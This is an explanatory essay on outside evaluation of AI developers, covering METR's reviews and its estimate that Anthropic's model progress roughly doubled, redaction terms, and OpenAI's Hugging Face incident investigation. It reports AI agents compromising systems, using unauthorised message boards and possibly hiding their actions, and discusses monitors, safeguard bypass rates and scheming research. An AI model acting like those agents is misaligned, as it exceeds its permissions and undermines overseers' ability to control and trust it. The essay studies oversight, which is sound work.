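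METR says the tests included four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges. The pilot assessed each company's situation over a month, whereas each Anthropic review concerned a particular report. METR thinks periodic company-wide assessments are more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one AI model when it goes on sale. That makes sense, because a developer's most capable AI model may be unreleased. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

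METR openly acknowledged how much it had conceded to get the companies to take part. A company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. The public therefore knows that four companies finished but can't tell whether a fifth dropped out. This matters most for a company with something to hide, which could see where the work was heading and leave without explanation.

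The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. Readers of the four-company report therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what was relevant, and can't see where it was applied. In the 2025 sabotage report, by contrast, Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred.

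METR also held back to preserve its relationships with the companies. It objected to redactions only when it thought the matter was important, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. Omitting such claims is ordinary good practice, but an organisation that needs the companies' cooperation for its next assessment, as METR does, may unknowingly demand stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. A commenter under METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

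METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. The concessions may have been worth making once, because the four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information than it had received in earlier evaluations. They would be harder to defend in a regular assessment that legislators relied on.

### Reviewing an argument and building one

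For the Anthropic reports, Anthropic chose the threats, gathered most of the evidence and wrote the argument, and METR reviewed it for weaknesses. In the four-company pilot, METR did an independent assessment. It chose the question, ran tests and made its own estimate of the risk.

A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument tends to see only the risks the developer listed. METR noticed some omissions, such as acceleration before full automation, but only in the sections it reviewed, and its Anthropic reviews did not cover chemical and biological weapons. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.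 Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August 2026 risk report. By then METR had published three reviews of the company's reports, which a reader could easily have taken for a check on the whole company.

Reviewing an argument also gives limited protection against a dishonest developer. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, including the estimate of effective compute. If Anthropic had given a false answer about its training in 2025, METR would probably not have known.

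An independent assessment can miss flaws in the developer's reasoning. METR's outside evidence in May supported the conclusion in Anthropic's report that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. If METR had only estimated the risk independently, it would have agreed with Anthropic and might never have looked at the survey. Anthropic could then have used the same survey for a much more capable model. Independent assessors also have blind spots, and even when they run their own tests, they rely on the developer for facts about internal use and monitoring.

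Outsiders can do some of this review using only public documents. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's finding that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed, but found that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimated that the human participants in one test had two to ten times the model's resources, which might have made the model look weaker than it was. They could not tell how much this mattered without more information. METR was able to raise such doubts with Anthropic, and METR dropped or softened several objections after Anthropic answered privately.

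They were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the non-public evidence on these weapons for Mythos 5.1. At a minimum, they recommended an approach SecureBio had described in a report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. An outside assessor would see all the non-public data behind the developer's finding, ask follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusion about the risk. This would combine the two approaches, but the assessor would still depend on data the developer had chosen to collect.

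When SecureBio tests AI models, it requests versions without safety training and keeps one set of tasks secret from everyone outside the organisation. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the secret ones, its score on the shared tasks may reflect practice more than ability. A reviewer could not discover this just by reading the developer's risk report.

Even a reviewer with only a few weeks could list the main ways the AI model might cause harm before opening the developer's report, with a rough estimate for each and the evidence that would change it. The reviewer could then start by asking about any danger on the list that the report leaves out.

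## How METR measured Anthropic's rate of progress from internal data

In May 2026, METR advised Anthropic to support its claims about automated research with more than staff opinion, for example with figures on how quickly its training methods were improving. METR staff examined such figures while working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and published their findings on 5 November.

METR asked whether Anthropic's AI models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research. It also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further.

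### The data and the interviews

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The study was separate from the work of the six embedded METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described their access.

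METR's summary of what it received appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It includes:

- test scores of internal AI models, with sample tasks and the amount that AI agents spent on them
- the computing power used for training, and past gains in the efficiency of training methods
- staff numbers, and which people Anthropic credited with which advances
- the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys
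- documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR also held about 15 interviews. METR and Anthropic had agreed in advance on a wide range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant data.

Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believes nobody else at Anthropic knows as much about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably saved METR weeks, but it also let employees of the company under review influence how METR understood the evidence. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence" in forming its conclusions, ETV Bharat reported.

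Scores from unreleased AI models were especially important. METR knew three recent unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. The data also included another unreleased model from 2022.

### From test scores to a ratio of 1.9

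METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index assumes that an AI model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

A is the AI model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and k sets how sharply scores rise with ability. If A equals D, the AI model scores 50%. With k at 0.1, an AI model 10 points above the test's difficulty scores 73%, and one 20 points above scores 88%. A computer program searches for the values of A, D and k that best reproduce all the known scores. This method can put old and new AI models on the same scale, as long as enough of them have taken overlapping sets of tests.

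METR then compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points per month since October 2025) / (points per month before)

METR found that Anthropic's AI models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. A year of progress at the new rate would have taken almost 23 months at the old one, which is why METR says Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one.

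METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It excludes 1, so random variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the whole change. But the interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of calculation. Bot Mutiny reported that other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and a result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

An analyst who picks the date of the break after seeing where the line on a chart seems to bend will tend to find a bigger change than one who chose the date beforehand. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly guarded against this by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and comparing how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. In April 2026, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. However, it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models,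 so a steeper line does not by itself show that AI is doing the research.

### Adding the unreleased AI models

Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration had been rising for weeks, from 1.5 or more in its document for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 by adding newer AI models that Anthropic had not released.

An example with invented numbers shows how a few extra points can do this. Suppose the index rose by 1 point a month before October 2025, and the best AI model released since then came eight months later with a gain of 13.6 points, or 1.7 a month. Suppose also that an unreleased AI model at twelve months has gained 22.8 points, or 1.9 a month. The index must then have risen by 9.2 points in the last four months, or 2.3 a month, which is 2.3 times the rate before October 2025.

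The newer scores also help to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the internal scores rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one big leap with Mythos and otherwise progressed at the old rate, which someone looking only at released AI models could still argue. This matters for forecasting because a steeper trend could continue, whereas a company may not repeat a single leap.

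Adding unreleased AI models can also create the same date problem as OpenAI's chart if an analyst plots released models by release date and internal ones by the end of their training. In the invented example, moving the last model from month 12 to its likely release in month 14 reduces the acceleration from 1.9 to about 1.6. Anyone repeating this study at another company should use the same kind of date for every model.

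### From 1.9 to "about two"

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its AI models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This overall estimate is a judgement based on all the evidence, including evidence METR could not publish. It covers "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and a clear measure of success.

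METR had reasons to expect a lower figure. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, and Anthropic's progress depends partly on adding computing power. According to METR, a marked acceleration would therefore probably require remarkable growth in other inputs. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate of about two but still had serious disagreements, so saying "METR found that progress has doubled" slightly overstates the finding.

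### Ruling out training computation

A company can improve its AI models faster by spending more on computing power. METR had Anthropic's figures for training computation in many areas, and said it was confident that faster growth in this computation did not cause the acceleration.

Computing power could still have grown a lot, but it would explain a steeper line only if it had grown faster after October 2025 than before. Suppose a developer had increased its training computation fourfold every year, and each fourfold increase added the same number of points to the index. Continuing at that rate would have kept the line straight. If computation had caused all the earlier progress, the developer would have needed about a 14-fold increase in one year to reach 1.9 times the old rate. If it had caused only half, the developer would have needed about a 49-fold increase. A change that large would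 be hard to miss in the company's records, even if some were incomplete.

Other possible causes remain, such as more computing power for experiments, more researchers, or a few unusually good ideas. METR says causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration.

### Why METR credits AI with about 80%

METR thinks AI now causes most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it is very unsure of the figure. If the rate of progress has doubled, the simplest reading is that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

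METR couldn't get the 80% figure from the index, which would rise the same way whatever the cause. It had to combine the evidence on computing power with interviews, surveys and other internal data, much of which the public can't see. The Indian Express reported that AI's contribution grew during the year, so METR could reasonably give AI most of the credit in October 2026 and much less in late 2025.

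Staff told METR that AI mainly helps people do research, and contributes much less by working entirely on its own. METR saw signs that this would soon change. McCandlish also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. People may therefore still limit the speed of research, and the pace could rise again if AI takes over more of their work.

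Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate AI's effect. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if each line is as useful as before, AI coding tools alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. For example, if AI writes longer code for the same job, eight times as many lines would represent much less than eight times as much work.

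### Staff claims of twelvefold productivity

In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal AI model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reported that METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey.

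Even if every answer were accurate, research would still need computing power for experiments. Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a formula like this:

P = L^a × K^(1−a)

P is the pace of research, L is the amount of effective labour, K is the computing power for experiments, and a, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If labour increases twelvefold and computing power stays the same, the pace rises 2.1 times when a is 0.3 and 3.5 times when a is 0.5. Nobody knows the right value of a for Anthropic, so even a perfectly accurate poll would not be enough to work out how much faster the company was progressing.

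People may also overestimate the value of AI's help because they notice how quickly it finishes a task. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median answers were that AI had made participants' work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected this difference and still saw reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

METR considered the polls and interviews consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. But under the formula, a claim of twelvefold productivity is also compatible with many other results, so this agreement is only weak evidence of a doubling.

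### Where the estimate could be wrong

Most tests in an index like AECI use tasks that a computer or a marking scheme can grade. AI developers can train their models on similar tasks because correct answers are easy to reward, so the models may improve faster on these than on work whose quality is a matter of opinion. METR acknowledged this and said it was less certain how the acceleration applies to broader and vaguer tasks.

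Naam makes a stronger version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI succeeding at much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, and improving more slowly. The length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's earlier trend would suggest. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI. The criticism therefore doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, but it does suggest asking next for success rates on real research tasks, measured the same way every few months.

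The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. METR listed reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like an acceleration. In the invented example, if the typical rate was 1.2 points a month instead of 1, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6.

METR got only 1.4 when it included AI models from all developers, and it offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, and if they made its past progress look slow, the 1.9 could be too high. Or Anthropic's AI models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' are, in which case the 1.4 is a weaker guide to Anthropic's progress. Anthropic may also have accelerated more than its rivals.

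| Estimate | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | Anthropic's published figure, without the newest unreleased AI models |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI scores, including those AI models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | AECI scores, with other choices in the analysis |
| 1.4 | AI models from all developers |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's judgement from all the evidence |

The true figure could also be higher than 1.9. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that AECI had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. It may have done so for Model 2, which scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 even though Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement for internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* equated those 1.5 points to about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out general skills that Model 2 didn't need for its work inside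 the company.

METR's forecast is less certain than its measurement of past progress. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident that it has found them all.

### The redactions

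METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything non-public, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table was difficult to write because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

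McCandlish said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He called the decision a trade-off that he still thought was right, though Anthropic was continuing to weigh it. The argument is strongest for the details of training methods, which a rival could copy, and weaker for the size of the acceleration, because knowing how much Anthropic sped up wouldn't teach a rival how to do the same. But NDTV reported that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

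Readers can see the internal AI models' points on METR's chart, but they can't test the models or check most of the reasoning from the 1.9 figure to the wider conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

Mowshowitz suspects that the public report contains only the arguments METR was allowed to make, and that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger. He may be right, but METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Another expert with full access might therefore reasonably reach a different estimate. A second team could test this by using the unredacted report to make its own estimate before reading METR's.

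### Anthropic's early warning threshold

METR published a second document on the same day, about Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version of that report, Anthropic said AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two, but it was less certain in the private version. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, Brinsa reported. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

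METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the AI models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the acceleration study, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

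These measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. If a safety commitment depends on whether a measurement crosses a threshold, the developer should decide beforehand what happens when the uncertainty range includes that threshold. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless the evidence makes that unlikely, so with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a threshold of two would count as crossed.

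### The effect on outside forecasts

According to Mowshowitz, the study persuaded many people to expect advanced AI sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly because he had already expected something similar.

The effect on a forecast depends heavily on which figure the forecaster uses. An ability expected to take four years at the old rate would take about 2.1 years at 1.9 times that rate, 3.1 years at 1.3 times, and 1.3 years at 3 times.

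Some forecasts also assume that progress will keep accelerating. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. METR's study makes this more believable, but the 1.9 figure doesn't imply it, because progress can speed up once and then continue at a constant rate. Naam thinks such forecasts, including recent ones from the leaders of the AI Futures Project, rely too much on tests and too little on data from real work.

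McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy and what new precautions it will take. Anthropic could make that analysis much more useful by giving consistent dates for its AI models, the acceleration with and without unreleased models, and a range for how much of the acceleration comes from AI. A competitor couldn't learn how to train a better model from any of these.

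## Settling what the reviewer may publish

The terms of METR's November study let Anthropic remove anything non-public, so the company could cut most of the informative evidence. Reviewers usually can't negotiate better terms once they have findings. By then, the developer knows what it would like to hide, and the reviewers have spent months on the work and may hope to be invited back.

The two sides should therefore answer five questions before either knows what the review will find:

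1. Who decides what the report concludes? This should be the reviewer, including how confident the conclusion sounds. A developer can correct factual mistakes without having a say in the verdict.
2. What may the developer remove?
3. Who settles a dispute about a removal? If the agreement names nobody, the developer usually wins, because the reviewer has signed a promise of confidentiality.
4. How long may the developer take to comment? The four companies in METR's pilot had a week. Without a deadline, a developer can hold up a report indefinitely and never actually refuse it, and the findings may be obsolete once a newer AI model is out.
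5. Does the public find out if someone abandons the review?

Practice already varied widely in 2025. *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, offered a range of possible arrangements. These ran from letting evaluators publish without the company's approval once the AI model was released to having the company review the report and publish it itself.

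The arrangement for METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to classify. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Because METR had final approval, it didn't have to put its name to anything it thought was false, but readers can't tell what the summary said before any edits by Anthropic.

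### The negotiations of September and October 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". It added that assessors and developers should agree on scope and access before testing, and that developers should still be able to protect sensitive information.

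Reuters reported that the companies were less generous in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

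Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

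Both replies are compatible with what the two people told Reuters. Anthropic did not deny that the account fitted some of its discussions, and OpenAI doesn't need to approve a full text if it can remove whatever it considers confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which an evaluation firm can't publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but almost everything a reviewer learns inside an AI developer is confidential. A reviewer could therefore be free to publish the conclusion that the risk is higher than the company says but unable to give any reasons for it. However, the claim about strict control comes from two unnamed people, who may have had a stake in the talks.

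Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. Reuters listed three of the conditions:

- independent control of findings
- broad access to the developers
- protection from retaliation.

The signatories also argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developer they assess, as Tom's Guide reported.

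A reviewer who can lose access over a harsh sentence may not write it, so protection from retaliation affects what gets published. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for access. An agreement can bar the developer from cutting the current review short because of a finding, but it can't easily make the developer invite the same reviewer back next year.

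On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. These requests are modest, since a developer that accepted all of them could still redact a great deal, though it could not hide having done so.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded staff the next day. The company can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material. CNA reported that the redactions cover much the same areas that are off limits to METR's embedded staff.

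That is much closer to Amodei's pledge. But reviewers in Anthropic's lowest access tier still need the company's approval to publish, which gives a new reviewer a reason to make its first report mild.

These terms also don't apply to everything METR writes about Anthropic. METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress came out three weeks later with much broader redactions, because METR did the study separately from the embedded work. Someone who remembered the October announcement could easily have assumed that the narrow terms applied. Every report should therefore state its own terms near the top. Developers can help by publishing their standard terms. OpenAI, for example, has described the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers.

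### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports three outsiders' findings on the July break-in at Hugging Face and explains what OpenAI let them ask, see and publish. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI.

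On 29 July the reviewers and OpenAI settled on seven questions. Six concerned which AI models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. That is a fair question, but a "yes" would put some of the blame on the test.

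OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either. They also had to leave out whether the incident was part of a pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

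A legislator who wants to know whether something similar could happen again would need answers to most of those excluded questions. Limits on scope can therefore keep a finding out of print as effectively as a redaction. These limits were defensible for an investigation planned to last two days, and the report lists them clearly.

The two days became six, over three visits. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their draft reports that the data were incomplete. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues write that they significantly expanded and revised the report as a result.

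OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but it also had a reason to, since they could otherwise have published the gap as a limitation. An agreement should give reviewers the right to describe missing data, and extra days if important data arrive late.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can see which words are the agents' own.

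The report begins with a "redaction summary statement", in which the investigators say that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR had used a similar statement in its report on four companies. The statement is useful because the investigators would have had to change it if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe the removal. But it covers only their conclusions about the seven agreed questions, so it would still have been true if OpenAI had removed a fact that mattered only to an eighth question.

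The investigators also changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other comments from OpenAI. In a footnote, they admit that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This awareness affected their judgement calls when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stand by their conclusions.

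This admission is unusually candid, and the worry behind it is reasonable. No law required OpenAI to invite them, and a report that embarrassed the company over trivial matters could have prevented the next investigation. But readers don't know which sentences were softened, or by how much. The reviewer could fix part of this by listing the changes it made after the developer's comments, at least by type. It could also publish a hash of the draft before sending it to the developer, so that a court or regulator could later confirm what the draft said.

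OpenAI also wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the investigation. The three outsiders did not see it before publication or check its claims. To stop a developer from using a reviewer's credibility to support unchecked claims, the agreement should let the reviewer see in advance any passage about the review and correct it publicly.

### Apollo's terms with OpenAI

Apollo Research negotiated more detailed terms for its four months at OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports on subversion by AI models, one about training and the other about tests, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

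According to Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quoted, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The word "simply" leaves unclear what happens when a fact is both confidential and embarrassing. If a secret test shows that a monitor missed half of the suspicious behaviour, OpenAI could truthfully say that the test is confidential. Apollo could then ask whether OpenAI would also want to remove the figure if the monitor had caught 99%. If OpenAI has published similar figures when they were good, it has a weak case for hiding this one.

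Facts that Apollo learns from staff have a separate rule. Apollo can't publish them unless it establishes them independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, which is an official statement that they are true. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo would have three options:

- It finds the gap in the monitor's logs and publishes it.
- It asks OpenAI for an attestation, gets one and publishes the fact.
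- It asks and OpenAI declines. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule helps keep false claims out of the report. Employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a false claim in an official-looking report could do lasting damage. The reviewer's right to report a refusal also discourages the company from refusing. But the company still decides whether to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself, and it learns that someone has been talking to the reviewer. The agreement should set a deadline for attestations, since otherwise OpenAI could delay its answer until the report was finished.

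The rule is more restrictive when combined with Apollo's list of approved staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern might decide not to contact Apollo at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things assessors learn informally.

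Thezvi reported that three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI, who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report, said the arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The stated reason for the firings involved improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

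Transluce can't publish what its six-week assessment finds about AI models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable. A ban that ended when OpenAI released the model, or after a fixed number of months, would protect most of the same secrets. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI's ability to dictate different terms to each assessor, which makes the reports harder to compare.

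### Reviews that disappear

All these terms apply only if the review ends in a report. METR's four-company pilot let companies drop out without public notice, and such a rule can mislead the public even if nothing is redacted.

Suppose reviewers carry out ten reviews, of which seven are favourable and three are unfavourable. The developers withdraw from two of the unfavourable ones before anyone outside hears about them. The public then sees eight reviews, 88% of them favourable, when the true share is 70%.

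Each of the seven favourable reviews is still good evidence about the AI model it covers. But the public makes a mistake if it judges the whole industry by these reviews, or assumes that a model with no published review was never reviewed.

The remedy for this is to announce every review when it starts, in a public register that lists the developer, the reviewer, the question and the expected date of the report, and from which nobody may delete an entry. Better redaction rules can't correct the problem, because there is no text to redact. In the example, the public would see seven favourable reviews, one unfavourable review and two that never appeared. The share of favourable reviews must be between 70% and 90%, depending on what the missing two would have found. Journalists and legislators would also know which two developers to ask about the missing reviews.

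To reduce the remaining uncertainty, another rule could let the developer withdraw only before it sees preliminary findings, and let the reviewer publish at least its conclusion after that. If withdrawals are unrelated to the results, losing two of ten reviews leaves an average of 5.6 favourable reviews out of eight, which is still 70%. But developers can often guess from a reviewer's questions where the work is heading, so this rule can't replace the register.

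Medicine had the same problem with drug trials that companies never published. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish new clinical trials unless the researchers registered them before enrolling patients.

The strongest objection to a register is that it would deter developers while reviews are voluntary. METR allowed silent exits for this reason. Some of the deterred developers would have withdrawn after bad findings anyway, so their reviews would have been lost even without a register. But the public would also lose favourable reviews of nervous developers, and developers would lose private warnings that might have led them to fix something. Those losses seem acceptable once legislators rely on the reviews.

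Reviewers can do part of this on their own. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public list of its assessments, records that Apollo examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and "declined to provide any formal assessment". Readers therefore know that a review took place and won't mistake the lack of a verdict for approval.

Several evaluation organisations also disclose their working conditions under the voluntary AEF-1 standard, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In one disclosure, SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing its Astra model, but that SecureBio got only four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A reader who knows this will give a reassuring result less weight.

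### Four ways to handle a disputed sentence

Suppose a reviewer writes in a draft, "Testers got past the safeguards in half of their attempts by using method X," and the developer wants to remove the sentence. The remedy the two sides chose beforehand determines what readers see.

| Remedy | What readers see | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed redaction categories | "Half of their attempts", with the method marked as removed because it would help attackers | The developer stretches a category to cover the figure as well |
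| Reviewer's statement on what was removed | No sentence, but a note that the developer removed a fact important to the conclusion about safeguards | Readers can't tell whether the figure was 5% or 50% |
| Neutral arbiter | Whatever the arbiter allows, probably the figure without the method | A ruling takes time, and few qualified people are independent |
| Delayed release | The whole sentence, once the developer has fixed the weakness | The decision that needed the figure has already been made |

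Narrow, fixed categories do the most to prevent disputes. "Intellectual property" is too broad, because a developer can apply it to almost any number. "Details that would let another developer reproduce a training method" is narrow enough for a reviewer to argue that a particular number doesn't qualify. The agreement should also list facts that the developer can never remove, such as the scope of the review, the access the developer refused, and the reviewer's conclusions and confidence in them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), similarly advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits.

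A reviewer's statement takes almost no effort to add, and METR already uses one. It works best if the reviewer says which conclusion the missing text supports and whether the text makes the risk look higher or lower. Saying whether the risk looks higher or lower can sometimes reveal something about a trade secret, and a developer may object for that reason, but "the removed evidence made us more worried" is very unlikely to help a competitor.

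An arbiter would be most useful when the reviewer and developer still disagree after applying the categories. Florida's hurricane commission plays a similar role when its visiting experts dispute a trade secret. Finding an arbiter is hard because, as NPR reported, the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide and people with the right expertise have usually had contact with the companies. A retired judge advised by an engineer from another industry might be good enough, because the arbiter has to decide only whether a passage fits an agreed category. If the arbiter doesn't rule within, say, ten working days, the reviewer should be free to publish everything except details that could help someone cause physical harm.

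Delayed release suits secrets that lose their value with time. It should apply to the evidence but not the conclusion. For example, the reviewer could immediately publish its estimate of how much progress has accelerated, and publish the figures on training efficiency a year later. A neutral body would hold the full text and release it automatically on the agreed date, unless the developer persuaded the arbiter that a particular passage was still dangerous.

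## Who grants access, who pays and what law could add

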